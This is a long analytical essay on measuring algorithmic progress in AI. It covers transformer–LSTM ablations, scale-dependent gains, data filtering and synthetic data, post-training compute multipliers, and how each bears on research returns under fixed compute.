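In an ablation, researchers take a modern model, swap one component for its older version, and retrain it on the same data. They then compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss, which gives the newer component's compute multiplier. Changing one component at a time lets researchers identify which inventions made AI cheaper, which they can't do from records of past models and prices.

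Ablations also avoid the bias that Whitfill described in the historical estimates, since one team trains every model with the same skill and data. But the team has to tune both versions equally well, and it can usually afford to test only small models. This is a serious limitation because some inventions help far more in large training runs.

### Modest gains at small scale

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, who also did the price study, ran ablations for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 400 times smaller than the largest GPT-2. Training it on web text took about 10^15 operations.

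| Newer component | Older component | What it affects | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GeLU | The function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | How the model keeps track of word order | 1.44 |
| Pre-RMSNorm | Post-RMSNorm | Where the network rescales its internal signals | 1.87 |
| Cosine schedule | Earlier schedules | How the size of training steps changes over time | Under 1.05 |
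| AdamW | SGD | The rule for adjusting parameters | 1.7 to 1.9 |

The papers that introduced such improvements generally reported larger gains than later comparisons did. Tuning may explain some of the difference. SGD performed very badly when each training step used many examples, but with smaller batches and other settings from recent research it came within a factor of two of AdamW. When the team kept AdamW but reverted everything else in the table to older versions, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, because the gains overlap.

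Replacing the transformer with an LSTM made a bigger difference. LSTMs were the leading language models before the transformer, and they read text one token at a time, carrying forward a running summary. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach the same loss. The team then multiplied this by published estimates of the gains from three things it had not tested: better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. The product was a gain of about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain that the historical study by Ho and colleagues implies.

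### Two loss curves with different slopes

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached with a given amount of training compute, C:

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's compute multiplier therefore grows in proportion to C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments it rose from 7.9 at 10^15 operations to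 about 29 at 3 × 10^16.

The only other improvement that clearly depended on scale was the Chinchilla rule. Developers who followed OpenAI's earlier advice, known as Kaplan scaling, put most of any extra compute into more parameters and too little into more data. The team calculated how much compute this wasted from the published Chinchilla equation instead of training models. The two rules perform about equally well at 10^20 operations, but the Chinchilla rule saves more and more compute in larger runs.

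Extending all these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the paper's figure for a frontier training run in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for 352-fold and the Chinchilla rule for another 3.7-fold. Everything that doesn't depend on scale contributes only 2.6-fold. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in its detailed analysis.)

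Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and its measured advantage over the LSTM has grown as training runs have gotten larger. The paper illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that get larger each year but never change in design. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A historical study that uses old models as its baseline would therefore find rapid software progress even if researchers had invented nothing new.

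### What happens to r when compute stops growing

Ho argued in his essay for Epoch AI that estimates of r credit researchers with gains that came from training existing designs with more compute. If research effort doubled every year from 2012 to 2023, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort would give very different returns depending on which gains we count.

| Gains counted | Total over 11 years | r if effort doubled each year |
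|---|---|---|
| All, with compute growing as it did | 3,360-fold | 1.1 |
| All, with compute held at 10^16 operations | About 20-fold | 0.4 |
| Only those that do not depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 0.1 |

The last row corresponds to growth of 0.09 log points a year, which matches the lowest of the four efficiency estimates in Tadepalli's calibration.

None of these values applies directly to a laboratory whose compute stops growing today, because its compute would be constant but already large. If developers had been able to train with 1.3 × 10^22 operations in 2012, switching to the transformer would have given them its full benefit at once, and the total gain by 2023 would still have been 3,360-fold. After the switch, they would have gained nothing more from the transformer without more compute. With a fixed stock of chips, r therefore depends on how often researchers make inventions that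 important. The paper found one in eleven years, plus the much smaller Chinchilla correction, which is far too few to estimate a rate. Between such inventions, the returns to designing better models could be close to the 0.1 in the table.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar calculation with earlier figures from the same research. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. The doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13, which would roughly halve r. The 155-fold improvement comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers.

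The same article argues that scale dependence could also make rapid progress with fixed compute more likely. Larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, and researchers may have explored few of them by the time compute stops growing. Good ideas are also easier to recognise when their effects are large. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss the difference. If automated researchers started work soon after a big increase in compute, they might find many such ideas. The past rate of discovery at smaller scales would then be weak evidence of how fast they would progress.

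Cunningham and colleagues describe the opposite extreme in an appendix, using a hypothetical case in which better algorithms improve capabilities only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Automated researchers could then invent excellent algorithms and still have to wait for more chips before the algorithms helped. Real improvements probably fall between the two extremes, since the transformer already had a clear advantage in tiny experiments.

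### Weak points in the extrapolation

The result for large models depends on extending the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so nobody knows whether the curve keeps the same slope up to 10^22. Small errors in the slopes also change the result a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the gain.

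Developers have spent years working out how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Better training settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap or change the slope of their curve. Earlier research gives mixed support for the difference in slopes. A study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, but a study of machine translation found that transformers and designs that partly used LSTMs improved at similar rates with more data.

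The treatment of mixture-of-experts models may cause an error in the other direction. Based on earlier papers, the team assumed that these models give at most a twofold gain at any scale. Forethought cites two other studies. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and both find that the gain grows with compute. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, gave a possible reason for the low estimates: mixture-of-experts models and ordinary ones need different amounts of data per active parameter, so a comparison that doesn't adjust this separately for each will understate the difference. If the gain is larger and grows with compute, scale dependence explains even more of past progress than the team claims.

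The experiments also cover only part of what makes models better. They measure text prediction, not performance on useful tasks, and they don't test post-training, whose gains may also depend on scale. The estimated gain from better data comes from other papers and isn't included in the 3,360-fold total. One critic listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that the team didn't test. The team replied that many of them came after 2023, the end of the period it was trying to explain.

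### Whether researchers need large experiments to find large gains

Scale-dependent inventions cause a further problem if researchers can't see their value in small experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, distinguishes compute-independent advances, which already help small models, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm without a lot of compute. His team tested several techniques on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a compute multiplier of about 3.5. One of them, FlashAttention, mainly saves time rather than arithmetic operations, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.33 that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

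By contrast, Josephson estimates that the transformer brings a 10-fold to 50-fold gain in large runs and classifies it as compute-dependent. This classification seems wrong by his own definition, which counts an advance as compute-independent if its benefits appear in small models and continue or accelerate as the models grow. The ablations found an almost eightfold advantage for the transformer at only 10^15 operations. The Chinchilla rule fits his compute-dependent category better, since a laboratory limited to runs of 10^20 operations would have had little reason to adopt it. Researchers may therefore need large training runs to benefit fully from an invention, but not to discover it.

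Josephson's main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer had limited access to advanced chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson credits a mixture-of-experts design, a more memory-efficient attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other) and lower-precision arithmetic, all of which he says work best at scale. The two models also differed in their training data and much else, so the comparison isn't an ablation. Still, it suggests that scale-dependent methods can produce large savings for a developer with limited but substantial compute.

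Davidson argues that researchers can often predict large-scale results from smaller experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few experiments can now be run near frontier scale. Josephson replies that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to show how an improvement scales. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers could keep running experiments of that size, but they could not keep increasing the size as laboratories have so far.

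### The nanochat check

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) says he thinks that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, an improvement of about 30% a year. He stresses that he has no experience of training language models.

His example is nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. By Karpathy's account, training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, while nanochat cost $73, or about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how the saving might divide up:

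| Source of the saving | Gain over seven years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better training data | 8-fold | 1.35-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold | 1.29-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold | 1.26-fold |
| Code better adapted to the chips | 2.5-fold | 1.14-fold |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in computing power per dollar. The other three are guesses that bring the product to 600. Hardware's share may be larger, because newer chips also suit transformers better than their peak speed suggests. Byrnes gives data the largest share because GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational pages. An ablation that trains old and new models on the same data can't detect this gain.

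The example complicates the case for very low returns at constant compute. Both models are transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the gain, and nanochat didn't need a larger training run. On Byrnes's figures, software made training 100 times cheaper, a gain of about 1.9-fold a year. If effort had doubled each year, r would be about 0.95, compared with 0.1 for the scale-independent gains in the ablations. His split is too speculative to establish that value, but it suggests that the ablations miss much of the progress possible without more compute.

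Ho also thinks that better data might let software progress continue without larger training runs. He points out that capabilities improved over the previous year although training compute hardly grew, which is hard to explain by inventions that depend on scale. But the value of better data could also depend on scale. On balance, reviewing the evidence made him think a software intelligence explosion is less likely, though he doesn't rule it out. In pretraining, the risk of low returns on fixed hardware therefore seems greater for research on model design than for research on data.

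### Whether inference gains share the problem

Some inference gains would also slow down if training runs stopped growing. Byrnes attributes the roughly threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models mainly to distillation, which trains small models on the outputs of larger ones. As the largest models improve, the small ones do too, and soon match earlier, larger models. A commenter objected that distillation should produce a single jump in efficiency when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that a developer who starts with a better large model can distil it into a smaller model than before and still reach the same benchmark score. If he is right, inference efficiency keeps improving this way only while the large models improve, which has depended partly on more training compute.

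A laboratory could apply better code and lower numerical precision to the models it already has. Byrnes guesses that this kind of work can make a rushed first version 20 times more efficient, and that perhaps a threefold gain is still available many months later. These gains are limited because a chip can't do useful work more than 100% of the time, and a parameter can't take up less than one bit in the formats he considers.

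Much of this work currently goes into keeping up with new hardware. One commenter on Byrnes's article collected figures for large training runs from 2019 to 2025, in which chips achieved between 30% and 55% of their theoretical speed, with no strong upward trend. Engineers had to keep improving their code to maintain that level as systems grew. If the hardware stopped changing, they could put more effort into raising the percentage. Their research might then have high returns until the chips approached their theoretical speed.

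## Experiments on data curation and synthetic data

Ablations miss some of the gains from better data. Other researchers measure these gains by changing the training text while keeping the model and training method fixed. Their experiments show large gains for small models, but the benefit of filtering shrinks as training runs grow.

### How developers prepare training text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers extract the text from each page's code and can improve it in four main ways.

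- Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so the model memorises less and sees more variety.
- Quality filtering removes spam and repetitive text with simple rules, then keeps the pages that a small classifier scores highest.
- Mixing sets how much of the training text comes from each source, such as web pages, code and Wikipedia.
- Synthetic data is text that a model writes. Usually the model rewrites existing documents, for example as questions and answers, but it can also write new ones. If the aim is to copy a stronger model, this becomes distillation.

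### From test scores to compute multipliers

Suppose a model's score rises by 5 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and a better dataset adds 2 points without extra compute. To gain those 2 points with the old dataset, the developer would need 10^(2/5), or about 2.5, times as much compute. In general:

multiplier = 10^(points gained / points per tenfold increase in compute)

The multiplier becomes very large where extra compute barely raises the score. If ten times the compute adds only 1 point, a 2-point gain counts as a 100-fold improvement. If it adds half a point, the same gain counts as a 10,000-fold improvement. Measurement errors grow too. Half a point of noise changes the first multiplier by a factor of about 3 and the second by a factor of 10.

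### Filters and the tests that judge them

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a standard experiment for comparing datasets. Participants select text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, train a model with a fixed recipe at one of five scales, and test it on 53 tasks. The largest scale uses about 600 times as much compute as the smallest.

The team ran 416 experiments of its own. A better tool for extracting text from web pages added at least 2.5 points to the average score on a core set of tasks, while two deduplication methods scored within 0.2 points of each other. A model with 7 billion parameters scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, depending on the details of the quality classifier. Human judgements of quality were of limited use in finding good training text.

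A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the final dataset scored 64% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. This comparison is less reliable than the experiments with a fixed training recipe because the models differ in more than their data.

Researchers at Apple measured compute multipliers directly in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They trained more than 500 models, each using between about 10^19 and 10^22 operations. Their method, BETR, ranks web pages by how closely they resemble sample questions from ten benchmarks and keeps the top 10%. Its compute multiplier was 4.7 over text with only basic cleaning and about 2.1 over the DataComp-LM filter.

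The multiplier over unfiltered text ranged from 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, to 10.4 on a set of easy science questions. The team suggests that filtering helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents. How steeply the baseline improves with compute probably matters as well. In a larger training run, BETR added 1.9 points on WinoGrande and 2.1 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, yet the multiplier was 1.8 on WinoGrande and 9.5 on PIQA. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the multiplier was 2.8 even though unfiltered text scored 2.1 points higher than BETR in the larger run. These comparisons are loose because the multipliers come from smaller runs, but they are a reason to distrust a multiplier based on a single benchmark.

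BETR's gains also depended on closeness to the test. In the larger run, it beat the DataComp-LM filter by 1.7 points on the ten benchmarks it targeted but lost by 2.1 points on 39 others. The same dataset was therefore more efficient by one measure and less efficient by another. When the team targeted the 39 other benchmarks instead, BETR was only 0.1 to 0.2 points ahead of the DataComp-LM filter on each set. (A second pool of text gave it a somewhat larger lead on the original ten.)

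Less direct methods have a milder version of this problem. For example, Li and colleagues chose the examples for their classifier by trying out candidates and checking benchmark scores.

### Whether most algorithmic progress is data progress

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data explains a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2, which has nearly the same design but performs far worse. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, which contains vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better on text such as obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on these.

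Millidge acknowledges that he presents no detailed evidence. He proposes training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute, to see whether the change in design or the change in data mattered more.

An article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, reports an experiment in which a team trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest dataset contained web pages linked from Reddit, and the newest was a heavily filtered web crawl. The team compared how much compute each combination needed to reach the same average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

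| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 1.51-fold | 12.0-fold |
| Model recipe | 1.24-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Both | 1.57-fold | About 15-fold |

On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two separate gains. This split is approximate because the joint gain is much smaller than the product of the separate gains, 12.0 times 3.7.

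This supports Millidge's view for small models, but the largest training runs used only 10^19 operations. The tests may also have favoured some datasets. The Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and medical papers, did worse than the Reddit-linked pages, perhaps because the benchmarks consist mostly of questions in ordinary English. The experiment also doesn't measure how model research makes larger training runs possible, which the article describes as the main contribution of that research.

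Ho also credits better data with much of the measured progress. In his essay for Epoch AI, he finds Millidge's point about synthetic data the most convincing. When a large model writes the training text for a small one, researchers usually count only the small model's training compute, which makes the small model look more efficient than it is.

Ho isn't fully persuaded, though, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data and still find very fast progress. This is only moderate evidence against Millidge. Developers often don't disclose their training data, so the exclusions are probably incomplete, and even complete exclusions wouldn't remove the effect of better filtering. The 2.7-fold yearly gain that Ho and his colleagues found in text prediction is harder for Millidge to explain, since data chosen to resemble exam questions should improve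 text prediction much less.

### Filtering helps less as training runs grow

The Apple team found that the best share of text to keep grows with training compute, from the top 3% at 10^20 operations to 10% at around 10^22 and 30% at 10^23. The models saw each document only once, so a shortage of text can't explain the pattern. The team's explanation is that small models need carefully selected text, while large ones can learn from noisier but more varied text.

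In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering is necessary. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on the sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times. The smallest model did better with most of the filters than without any. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually predicted other text better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. Models of that size even benefited from extra web pages whose words the team had shuffled into random order.

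The more text there is, the more compute it takes before training on unfiltered text gives better results than training on filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters reached this point after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but needed about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Extending the trend, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens would outperform training on text selected by one common filter at about 10^30 operations, around 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs.

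The Apple results suggest a much earlier turning point. If the fitted curve continued, keeping all the text would become the best choice at about 4 × 10^25 operations, less than the largest runs use today. The team warns that the curve may change shape at larger scales, and that the shift is much slower when a developer overtrains a small model. The starting text also differed, since the Apple pool had already been cleaned and deduplicated, while the other included spam and pages in every language. Removing obvious junk therefore probably remains worthwhile at much larger scales than strict selection does.

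Strict filters also leave too little text. The DataComp-LM dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, but by the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat text, but Mohri and colleagues cite earlier research that found diminishing returns after about four passes. Four passes through this dataset would provide about 15 trillion tokens, and developers who overtrain their models want even more than the Chinchilla rule suggests.

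The benefit of filtering thus shrinks as compute grows, unlike the transformer's advantage, which increases. The 12-fold data gain in small models probably overstates the gain in the largest ones. If a company's compute stopped growing, the benefit of its filters would stop shrinking, but its training runs would already be at a scale where strict filtering helps less. Most of the datasets in that experiment were also selected from the same archive, and researchers will eventually have little left to gain by selecting from it again.

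### Rewritten and generated text

Synthetic data could relieve this shortage. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Wang and Renda, 2026) fits an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, the number of training tokens, the share of rewritten text and the number of passes through the original text. The compute budget includes rewriting, which many comparisons leave out.

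In one setting, real text was plentiful and an outside model rewrote it. A model trained on a mix of real and rewritten text predicted text from several kinds of websites better than the rewriter did, with a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. In the other setting, real text was limited, and the rewriter was a model of the same size trained only on that text. Adding its rewrites gave better results than the best run on real text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters, and this benefit can't have come from copying a stronger model.

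In both settings, the best share of rewritten text increased with the compute budget. This is encouraging for large training runs, where strict filtering helps less. But 3 billion parameters is small, and the experiment doesn't show that a developer could keep improving by repeating the process with each new model.

Synthetic text may also resemble the benchmarks more than web text does, which would make its gains look more general than they are. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring loss on real web text. The experiment used a model with 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens of real text, with no limit on training compute. Adding synthetic text lowered the loss, and adding more lowered it further. The result applies when real text is very scarce, and it gives no multiplier for a laboratory limited mainly by compute.

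DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the result, claims a much larger gain. According to the blog post *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, the company says training on its synthetic dataset BeyondWeb is 7.7 times faster than training on raw web data. Raw web data is a weak baseline, since filtering alone gave the Apple team a multiplier of 4.7 over text that had already been cleaned.

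The compute used to generate text also reduces the multiplier. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), preparing the synthetic data, including training the model that generated it, took 26.7% of total compute for a 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. If synthetic data halved the pretraining compute and its preparation took 19.2% of the new total, the true multiplier would be 1.6 instead of 2. The benefit of the synthetic data persisted after fine-tuning, which the Apple study had not tested.

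### Research effort and the data-generation loop

Yearly gains were 1.51-fold from data and 1.24-fold from model recipes. Nobody has measured how fast research effort grew in either area, but if it had doubled each year in both, these gains would imply an r of about 0.6 for data and 0.3 for recipes.

For data, effort includes researchers' work designing filters, compute for their experiments and for generating text, and payments to outside experts. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, at about $1 billion each, mostly from large AI laboratories. He guesses that this spending grows 3-fold to 4-fold a year. At that rate, a 1.51-fold yearly gain would imply an r of only 0.3 to 0.4. However, the spending growth and the gain are a poor match, because much of the money pays for expert answers and practice environments for reinforcement learning, while the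 gain comes from public web text.

More efficient inference reduces the compute needed to produce synthetic data, so it can also improve training efficiency. Writing a token takes about a third as many operations as training a model of the same size on it, and reading the original takes another third if it is equally long. If a developer rewrites all the training text and uses it once, rewriting takes 40% of the total compute. Cutting inference compute to a third would then make the whole process about 1.4 times as efficient, and eliminating it entirely would make the process only 1.7 times as efficient. In the 1.1-billion-parameter experiment, rewriting took 19.2% of the compute, so the same threefold saving would make the process about 1.15 times as efficient.

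These estimates hold the amount of generated text constant. A developer could instead use the savings to generate several versions of each document and keep the best, which might improve the data further. Operation counts also understate the chip time needed to generate text, because chips generate tokens less efficiently than they process training text. Even so, the effect seems modest compared with the threefold increase in AI researchers that the same inference gain would allow. More efficient inference also can't directly replace paid experts when they supply knowledge the model lacks.

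Automated researchers might speed up data research more by designing and testing datasets. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites Greenblatt, who has noted that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ideas that AI systems could simply test. These tests can take little compute. One run at the smallest DataComp-LM scale takes about 26 GPU-hours, compared with 3,700 for a standard run with 7 billion parameters. Across ten curation methods, results at the two scales had a correlation of 0.84. However, small runs favour stricter filters than large ones do, so researchers who relied on small runs could choose datasets that work less well in the final training run. To avoid this, they would have to test promising filters at several scales and extrapolate, which would use more of the limited compute for experiments.

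## Comparisons of post-training methods and scaffolding

Post-training and scaffolding start from a finished pretrained model, so researchers can test an improvement without paying for another pretraining run. Some improvements raise test scores as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. But many work by having the model use more compute on each task, so a fixed number of chips can support less research.

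### Expressing a gain as pretraining compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimates compute multipliers for more than a dozen post-training and scaffolding improvements. Each multiplier is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the improved model and C′ is the training compute a model without the improvement would need to match it.

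The estimates relied on published results, mostly cases in which a small improved model beat a larger plain one, and involved no new experiments. In one case, researchers trained a model to judge solutions to mathematical word problems. A 6-billion-parameter model that generated 100 solutions and submitted the one rated highest did better than a 175-billion-parameter model without this step. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the multiplier was at least about 26.

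| Technique | Test | Compute multiplier | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Facts, mathematics and dates | Over 20 | Unchanged |
| Training on coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | Coding | Over 22 | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Many benchmarks | Over 9 | 10 times as much |
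| An agent that searches through possible solutions | Coding | Over 10 | About 80 times as much |
| Choosing the best-rated of 100 solutions | Mathematics | Over 26 | 200 times as much |

Most single techniques had a multiplier between 5 and 30, and the extra training usually took less than 1% of the pretraining compute. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers can't get the same gains again from current models, which already use tools and reason step by step.

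The method is unreliable for very large gains. One team fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers and had it submit its most common answer to each question. Extrapolating from the scores of plain models gave a multiplier of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of their estimates of this kind implausibly high. No one could carry out the pretraining run this multiplier describes, because there isn't enough text for a run that much larger than today's.

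Some multipliers also apply to very few kinds of task. Training a model to follow instructions improved its results on instruction-following tests as much as multiplying compute by over 3,900 would, but it gave no gain on many other language tests. If no plain model of any size tested can do a task, C′ can't be estimated, and the comparison can only show that the multiplier exceeds the range of models tested. Converting gains into inference compute can fail in the same way. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning has let models complete tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference compute.

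### Reasoning models and longer answers

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, and it learned to reason through reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Arden Berg measure the gain from this training by estimating how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted a curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their scores, and found that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and two families of models, their central estimate is about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

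The gain was fairly broad, with only about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showing essentially no improvement. However, creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken hardly benefited. Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning helps most where answers are easy to check. If so, it would help more with the parts of AI research that have a measurable result, such as making a program run faster.

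Reasoning models also write much more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off, and turning it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to extended thinking. Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), reanalysed the same data, comparing the two models at the same output length so that the extra tokens in the non-thinking version no longer counted as a benefit of training.

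| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. If Anthropic made other improvements, the training contributed even less than estimated. But the split understates the training's importance in one respect, because the older model had not learned to use such long chains of thought well.

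For automated research, only the gains at equal length require no extra inference compute. Suppose a laboratory's chips run 10,000 AI researchers, and a new reasoning method makes them write 30 times as many tokens per task, about the largest increase in Ord's data. The 10,000 researchers then finish only as many tasks as about 330 did before. If the method is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the laboratory could instead have used that much compute to pretrain a model about 3.2 times larger, under the Chinchilla rule. The same chips could then do the work of about 3,200 of the original researchers. The reasoning method saves a great deal of training compute, but each task uses almost ten times as much inference compute as it would with the larger model.

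Longer reasoning may still be worth the extra tokens when shorter answers fail, and the number needed can fall later. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much more concise between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. In the FrontierMath comparison from the price records, the tokens needed for a fixed score fell almost ninefold in eight months. Post-training can therefore also improve inference efficiency.

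### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning improves a model as it receives more compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted this equation to each run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

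R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C increases. C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Curves fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well, including in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

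Some design choices changed the performance ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and a different formula for turning rewards into updates also raised it substantially. So did larger batches, longer reasoning and a larger model. Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model improved. For example, the chips that generate attempts can keep working while other chips update the model, which reduces idle time. Methods that did better in short runs sometimes had lower ceilings.

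Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and reversed them one at a time. Most versions had nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. The update formula had seemed decisive in the original recipe but made little difference once the other choices were in place. Returning to the older formula lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, which means the model would need about 16% more compute to achieve 90% of its possible gain if C_mid stayed the same.

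An improvement in speed is easier to express as a compute multiplier than a higher ceiling is. According to the fitted curves, no amount of extra reinforcement learning would take the version with less precise arithmetic from 0.52 to 0.55. The multiplier for using more precise arithmetic depends on the target, and it is infinite for targets above the old ceiling.

Even a well-defined multiplier for reinforcement learning applies only to the compute spent on that stage. DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so halving the reinforcement learning compute would have saved less than 2% of the total. The same improvement would save 25% for a laboratory that spends half of its training compute on reinforcement learning.

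Estimates of the ceiling also depend on the choice of equation. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps. They fitted both the equation above and a simpler one in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler equation, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. A developer may therefore not know whether a recipe is close to its ceiling until it has paid for the longer run.

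### Ord's comparison of training and inference

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the returns to more reinforcement learning with the returns to more inference. It uses two charts of o1's scores on the AIME mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with the model. Neither chart has numbers on its compute axis, but both seem to span a 100-fold increase. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

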